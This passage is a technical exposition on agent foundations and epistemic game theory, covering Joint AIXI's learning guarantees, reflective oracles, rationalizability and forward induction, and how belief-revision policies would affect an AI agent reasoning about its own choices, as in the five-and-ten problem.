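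Full support doesn't guarantee that Joint AIXI learns, even in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 each time, and its reward equals the number it chose. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of choices, Joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match its choice. No program can generate that sequence, so no hypothesis accounts for the whole history and the agent has no grain of truth. A hypothesis with the right rule for rewards can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its hypotheses don't have to predict the actions.

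Some of the programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

The bad sequence is a worst case that an adversary would choose, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI's choices would ever produce such a sequence. They consider the worst case because Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes guarantees about those choices difficult.

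### Reflective oracles

A grain of truth is hard to provide when agents model each other. Suppose Ann considers a list of possible strategies for Bob, and Bob considers a list for Ann. Her best reply to her beliefs may not be on his list. If he adds it, his best reply may change to a strategy that isn't on her list, and so on. AIXI has the same difficulty, because none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI.

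In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even when the program can consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow either answer when the probability equals p.

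With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include universes that contain agents like itself. Earlier work used reflective oracles for agents that treat their actions as inputs, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that predict their own actions. They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the predictions of the agents' shared model. This oracle ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs, but it requires all the agents to start with the same prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

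Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. With such an oracle, the agent's hypotheses cover its own actions, so there is no reason to treat them as an adversary's. A program can also approximate one such oracle more and more closely, which suggests a way to approximate the agent. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues add that all the agents have to consult the same oracle, which makes their predictions of each other consistent from the start. They also say that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth.

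A reflective oracle can put the true universe among an agent's hypotheses, but it doesn't determine how much weight the agent gives to universes where the agent acts differently. The agent could still give most of that weight to universes where the tens are fake.

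## Rationalizability and the best explanation of a surprising move

One way to choose among explanations of an action is to assume that the person had a good reason for it. Some game theorists apply this idea to a player interpreting another's unexpected move. Others assume instead that the player draws no conclusion from the move and expects sensible choices from then on. Both approaches build on rationalizability, a theory of what rational players might do when they may not predict each other correctly.

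### Choices that some belief supports

Douglas Bernheim, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), and David Pearce, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), independently developed the theory of rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players' strategies, where that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best replies to beliefs of this kind. In a two-player game, we can find the rationalizable strategies by repeatedly removing any strategy that is strictly dominated by another strategy or by a random mixture of strategies.

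| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

1. Right always pays Bob 1 less than left, so he won't choose it.
2. Bottom is Ann's best reply to right, but she knows that Bob won't choose right. Against left and centre, bottom always pays her 1 less than top, so she won't choose it.
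3. The other four strategies survive, because top and left are best replies to each other, and so are middle and centre.

Top and centre are therefore both rationalizable, although together they give payoffs of only (1, 0) and are not a Nash equilibrium. Ann might choose top because she expects Bob to choose left, while Bob chooses centre because he expects Ann to choose middle. Each predicts a move the other could rationally make, but both predictions are wrong. Bernheim argues that rationality alone can't exclude such outcomes.

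In the table for the entry game, this method removes no strategies. Fighting is a best reply for an incumbent that is certain the entrant will stay out, so the empty threat is rationalizable. On the tree, the incumbent sees the entry before it chooses, so its earlier certainty can't justify fighting. A theory for game trees must therefore specify each player's beliefs at every node and require a strategy to be a best reply to those beliefs at every node the strategy itself doesn't rule out. This requirement makes the incumbent accommodate, but it doesn't determine Bob's choice at node 2 of the centipede game, which depends on what Ann's first move leads him to expect at node 3.

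### Why surprises need a policy

One might let Bob believe anything once Ann has done something irrational. The economist Kaushik Basu showed in 1990 that this leads to trouble. As Dekel and Gul present his argument, a theory of play can't meet all four of these requirements:

1. Rational players choose the best action at each node.
2. Players start out certain that the others are rational, and stay certain until they see a move that no rational strategy includes.
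3. After such a move, they can't rule out anything that player might do.
4. If a course of action might pay at least as much as one that the theory recommends, the theory allows it too.

Suppose that, under some theory, Ann should stop at node 1 of the three-move centipede. If she continued, Bob would think her irrational and couldn't rule out that she would continue again, so he might continue too. Ann might then collect 3 instead of 1, so the fourth requirement makes the theory allow her to continue. But if a rational Ann can continue, Bob has no reason at node 2 to doubt her rationality. He expects her to stop at node 3, so he stops at node 2, and continuing was a mistake because Ann gets 0 instead of the 1 she would have got by stopping.

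One can avoid this problem by replacing the third requirement with a policy for revising beliefs that specifies what Bob continues to believe about Ann when she surprises him.

### Looking for a good reason

The first policy is to keep believing in the other player's rationality for as long as possible. Pierpaolo Battigalli stated it as a "rationalization principle" in *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996). *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) made it precise using the concept of strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if she is certain of it at the start and after every observation that doesn't contradict it.

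The main example is a version of the battle of the sexes in which Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob a payoff of 2 each, or come in. If she comes in, each of them picks one of two concerts without seeing the other's choice. They want to go together, but Ann prefers Chopin and Bob prefers Mozart.

| | Bob: Chopin | Bob: Mozart |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Chopin | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Mozart | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

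In one subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann stays out because both would go to Mozart if she came in. Backward induction can't exclude this, since going to Mozart together is an equilibrium of the second stage. But coming in and then choosing Mozart would give Ann at most 1, while staying out gives her 2. So if she is rational and has come in, she must plan to choose Chopin. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he therefore chooses Chopin too. If Ann foresees this, she comes in and gets 3.

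Game theorists call this forward induction, because Bob reasons from a past move to a future one. In both outcomes, including the Mozart equilibrium, each player starts out certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. The outcomes differ only in whether Bob would still think Ann rational after she came in.

A player can sometimes strongly believe two claims joined into one when he can't strongly believe each separately. Suppose Bob starts out with two hypotheses, that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose Mozart. Together they imply that she stays out. If she comes in, he can keep either one but not both, so he can't strongly believe each of them. He can still strongly believe the joint claim, because her coming in refutes it and strong belief then puts no limit on which half he gives up. So what he concludes from a surprising move can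 depend on which assumptions he treats as separate.

It also depends on which beliefs he thinks Ann might have. If he can't imagine a rational Ann who expects him to choose Chopin, he will conclude from her coming in that she is irrational, and he may expect her to choose Mozart. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using models that contain every possible belief. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) works out what strong belief in rationality implies in models that may leave out some beliefs.

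### Falling back one layer at a time

Rational players can be more or less sophisticated in how they reason about each other. At the first layer, Ann is rational. At the second, she also strongly believes that Bob is rational. At the third, she also strongly believes that Bob is at the second layer. Under the best rationalization principle, a player assumes at each node that the others are at the highest layer consistent with their moves so far. The strategies that survive every layer are the extensive-form rationalizable ones, which Pearce defined differently when he introduced them in 1984.

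In the three-move centipede, the bottom layer rules out "continue, continue" for Ann, since stopping at node 3 gives her a higher payoff. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he expects her to stop there, so he stops at node 2. If Ann expects that, she stops at node 1. If she continued instead, Bob could no longer believe that she had predicted him correctly, but he could still believe that she was rational. He would conclude that she expected him to continue and planned to stop at node 3, so he would stop at node 2, as in backward induction.

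Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that this holds generally. If everyone sees all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between two outcomes, enough layers always lead to the backward induction outcome. The players' plans at off-path nodes can still differ from backward induction, as in this game by Philip Reny:

| Node | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover stops | If the mover continues |
|---|---|---|---|
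| 1 | Ann | 3, 0 | Bob moves at node 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 2 | Ann moves at node 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 2, 1 | Bob moves at node 4 |
| 4 | Bob | 0, 3 | the game ends at 4, 0 |

Under backward induction, the mover stops at every node. But suppose Ann continues at node 1. She has given up a guaranteed 3, and the only outcome that would give her more is the 4 at the end. If she is rational, she must be hoping for that, so she will continue at node 3 as well. Bob should then continue at node 2 and stop at node 4, which gives him 3 instead of 2. Ann foresees this and stops at once, so the outcome is the same as under backward induction, but Bob now plans to continue at node 2 instead of stopping there.

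Bob settles on an explanation in which Ann is rational but naive. To hope for 4, she has to believe that Bob would give up 3 at node 4 and take nothing. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, call this imagined Ann a "simpleton". A slip of the hand may well seem more likely. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle makes strong assumptions about how people revise their beliefs, and they don't recommend it for every situation.

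### When caution removes the explanation

A good explanation of a surprising move may also require a player to be more reckless than the players believe each other to be. Suppose Ann can stay out for a guaranteed payoff of 2. If she comes in, she can either take 1 or rely on Bob, which gives her 2 if he helps and 0 if he doesn't. Coming in to rely on Bob can be explained as rational if she is certain that he will help, because it is then as good as staying out. But if Ann is cautious, meaning that she gives each of Bob's strategies at least an infinitesimal probability, she never comes in.

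In 2021, the economist Aviad Heifetz and colleagues proposed prudent rationalizability, a solution concept that settles such conflicts in favour of caution. They defined it by removing strategies round by round, and left open whether it could be defined by narrowing down the players' beliefs instead. De Vito shows that it can. His players hold a cautious form of strong belief. As long as a hypothesis about the other players fits what a player has seen, that player treats every strategy that agrees with it as infinitely more likely than all the strategies that don't.

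The players have to apply this to every layer of sophistication. If Bob applied it only to the highest layer, a move by Ann that didn't fit that layer would leave him free to think her irrational, even if the move fitted a lower one. When he applies it to all of them, he falls back to the highest layer that fits, so the best rationalization principle works for cautious players too. In the example with the certain 2, no cautious and rational plan includes coming in, so if Ann does come in, Bob falls back to the bottom layer, where he may expect anything.

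De Vito's procedure is defined in terms of what players believe at each point of the game tree, but it matches the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies round by round, so one can calculate the result from the payoff table.

### Expecting good choices from now on

Under the second policy, players don't try to explain past moves. An early version is forward knowledge of rationality, Balkenborg and Winter's condition for backward induction. It requires that the player at the last node is rational, that the player before knows this and is also rational, and so on back to the first node. No player has to know anything about the players who moved earlier.

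They prove that no weaker condition about knowledge and rationality guarantees backward induction in all games with the same order of moves. If players depart from backward induction, the first mover either is irrational or doesn't know whether everyone will choose rationally later. Knowledge of payoffs also needs to run in only one direction.

This result uses Aumann's model, in which players don't revise their beliefs. The logicians Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper added belief revision in their 2009 paper *Keep "Hoping" for Rationality*. In their account, whether a player is rational depends on the choices still open to her, so past mistakes don't count against her. Bob can learn that Ann acted irrationally and still believe that she is rational. If the players are rational, and it is common knowledge that they will all keep believing in each other's rationality whatever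 happens, they reach the backward induction outcome.

Andrés Perea's version also covers games with hidden and simultaneous moves. In *Belief in the opponents' future rationality* (2014), each player believes at every stage that the others will choose rationally from then on. Common belief in future rationality means that players also believe at every stage that the others believe this, and so on. When everyone sees all earlier moves and nobody is indifferent between outcomes, this leads to backward induction at every node. In his earlier paper *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010), Perea explains that sequential equilibrium uses the same idea but adds assumptions, such as that each player believes the others are right about his or her beliefs.

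The two policies give Bob different advice in two of the three games:

| What Ann does | Bob looks for a good reason | Bob believes in future rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at node 1 of the centipede | She thought he would continue, and will stop at node 3. He stops. | She will stop at node 3. He stops. |
| Continues at node 1 of Reny's game | She hopes for 4 and will continue. He continues. | She will stop at node 3. He stops. |
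| Comes in, in the concert game | She is going to Chopin. He goes too. | She could rationally choose either concert. So could he. |

An analyst can't always combine the policies by selecting the sequential equilibria that also satisfy forward induction. Bob's plan to continue at node 2 of Reny's game is not part of any sequential equilibrium, so this method can't yield it. Perea makes the same point with a game of his own. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, propose a compromise in which players believe that the others will choose rationally in future and, in a limited sense, have done so in the past.

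Battigalli and De Vito separate what players plan from what they do, which lets Bob consistently believe that Ann is rational after watching her do something irrational. He can believe that she planned to stop at node 1, as she should have, but failed to carry out her plan, and that she will carry out the rest of it. If all players plan optimally, expect each other to follow their plans from each point on, and are certain throughout that the others think this way too, their plans match backward induction. No move can refute this certainty, because it concerns only how players think.

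On this account, whether Bob takes a surprising move to be deliberate depends on which policy he follows. Under the first, he concludes that Ann had a plan he hadn't thought of, and under the second, that she slipped. Neither conclusion follows from the rules of the game.

### Doing without a policy

In *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, Elchanan Ben-Porath studies players who are certain of each other's rationality only at the start of the game. He shows that the possible outcomes are those that survive the procedure for finding permissible strategies, which removes weakly dominated strategies once and then only strictly dominated ones. Play can therefore continue past node 1 of the centipede, because no policy restricts what a surprised Bob believes, and he may expect Ann to continue again.

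Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had arrived at the same procedure in 1990 by making players slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. They applied a stricter method, repeatedly deleting all weakly dominated strategies, to every game in which the players are almost certain that the payoffs are the stated ones. Any strategy that survives the weaker procedure in the original game survives the stricter one in at least one of these games. Dekel and Gul's explanation is that a surprised player can decide that the payoffs are not what they seemed. For Bob's purposes this is the same as doubting Ann's rationality, since someone who takes 2 when she could have 3 may be confused or may want something else.

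Uncertainty about payoffs also changes the best explanation of a surprising move. If Bob knows what Ann wants, he can explain her first move only by supposing that she misjudged him. If he doesn't, he can suppose that she prefers (2, 4) to (3, 1). With that preference, her move isn't naive, because Bob would continue if he knew she had it. So Bob can follow the first policy, look for the most rational explanation, and end up continuing at node 2.

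It also matters whether the player who made the surprising move will move again. In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) compare the centipede with a version in which a third player, Charles, takes over node 3 and has Ann's payoffs. In that version, Bob may have doubts about Ann, but she won't move again. If he treats Ann and Charles as independent, her move is no evidence about Charles, and Bob expects him to stop. Asheim and Brunnschweiler add this kind of independence to the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure, which then gives backward induction when each player moves only once but still allows play to continue when Ann moves twice. Without the independence, play could continue in both versions.

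### Explaining one's own choice

Battigalli and Siniscalchi don't model players' beliefs about themselves, so applying strong belief to one's own act goes beyond the concept's intended use. Still, a designer might want an AI agent to trust its own judgement, and the first policy would be a natural way to achieve that.

Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows that the five is genuine and is 99 per cent sure that the ten is too. If it expects to take the ten and asks why it might have taken the five, it will answer that the ten must have been fake. This answer is wrong but harmless, because the agent takes the ten anyway.

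Suppose the agent predicts from its past behaviour that it is about to take the five. It believes that a rational agent takes whichever bill is really worth more, while an irrational one picks at random. It uses Bayes' rule to infer from its predicted choice what the ten is likely to be worth.

| Chance it gives to being irrational | Chance that the ten is fake, given that it takes the five | Value of the ten |
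|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | $8.39 |
| 1% | 67% | $3.32 |
| 0.1% | 95% | $0.47 |
| none | 100% | $0 |

The more the agent trusts itself, the less it thinks the ten is worth. In the top row it changes its mind and takes the ten, but in the other rows it takes the five, as it predicted. An agent that strongly believes in its own rationality (the bottom row) concludes that taking the ten would pay nothing. The proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem reached the same spurious counterfactual through Löb's theorem.

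The policy can also make an excluded option look too good. Suppose the ten is certainly genuine, but there is one chance in a million that the five is a collector's item worth $1,000. The agent expects to take the ten. To value the five, the agent supposes that it takes the five and looks for a good reason for doing so. The only one is that the five is the rare bill, so the agent values it at $1,000, takes it, and almost certainly gets $5.

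Both mistakes come from treating the choice as a source of information, as Bob treats Ann's move. An agent bases its present choice on what it already believes, so it can't learn anything new about the bills by explaining that choice. But it can learn from an earlier choice. If the agent finds a record that it took the five yesterday after examining both bills, and it no longer remembers what it saw, it has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the ten.

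Game theorists have a rule against learning about the world from one's own deviation. Battigalli and De Vito include players' beliefs about themselves, and they require a player's beliefs about the others to be the same whether or not she follows her own plan. Their argument for this also works with the payoffs of the concert game. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will choose Chopin, but knows she would lower this to 20 per cent after coming in. At the start, she expects 2.4 from coming in and choosing Chopin, which is more than she would get by staying out. But she can predict that once she is in, she would expect 0.6 from Chopin and 0.8 from Mozart, so she would choose Mozart. She therefore stays out, although she would like to commit in advance to coming in and choosing Chopin.

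If the agent applied the same rule to the bills, it would stay 99 per cent sure that the ten is genuine, whichever bill it considered taking.

### Trusting one's later selves

An agent that applied belief in future rationality to itself would avoid the false inference about the ten without a separate rule. It would take the act it was considering as given, draw no conclusion from it, and ask only what would follow if it and everyone else chose well from then on.

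Belief in future rationality suits an agent that has to predict its own later choices. At node 1 of the centipede, Ann needs to know what she would do at node 3, even though she plans never to get there. She can assume that she would stop, because stopping would pay her more at that point, without explaining why she departed from her plan. This belief would also remove the expectation of later blunders, which can make the short-sighted agents of Meulemans and colleagues reject a good action.

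The fear may be justified, though, because language models' mistakes tend to cluster. An agent with that tendency would underestimate the downside of a risky step if it assumed it would choose as well after a failure as after a success. It would do better to estimate its later error rate from experience.

The policy also doesn't settle what the present act brings about. Perea's condition restricts beliefs about present and future choices but not about past ones, such as the predictor's choice in Newcomb's problem. The agent may therefore believe either that the contents of the opaque box would match its choice if it chose differently, or that they would stay the same.

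In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the condition does give an answer, because it also applies to moves that other players make at the same time. A copy rational in the game theorist's sense defects, so the agent expects to get 0 if it cooperates. But if the agent did cooperate, the copy would too, and each would get 2.
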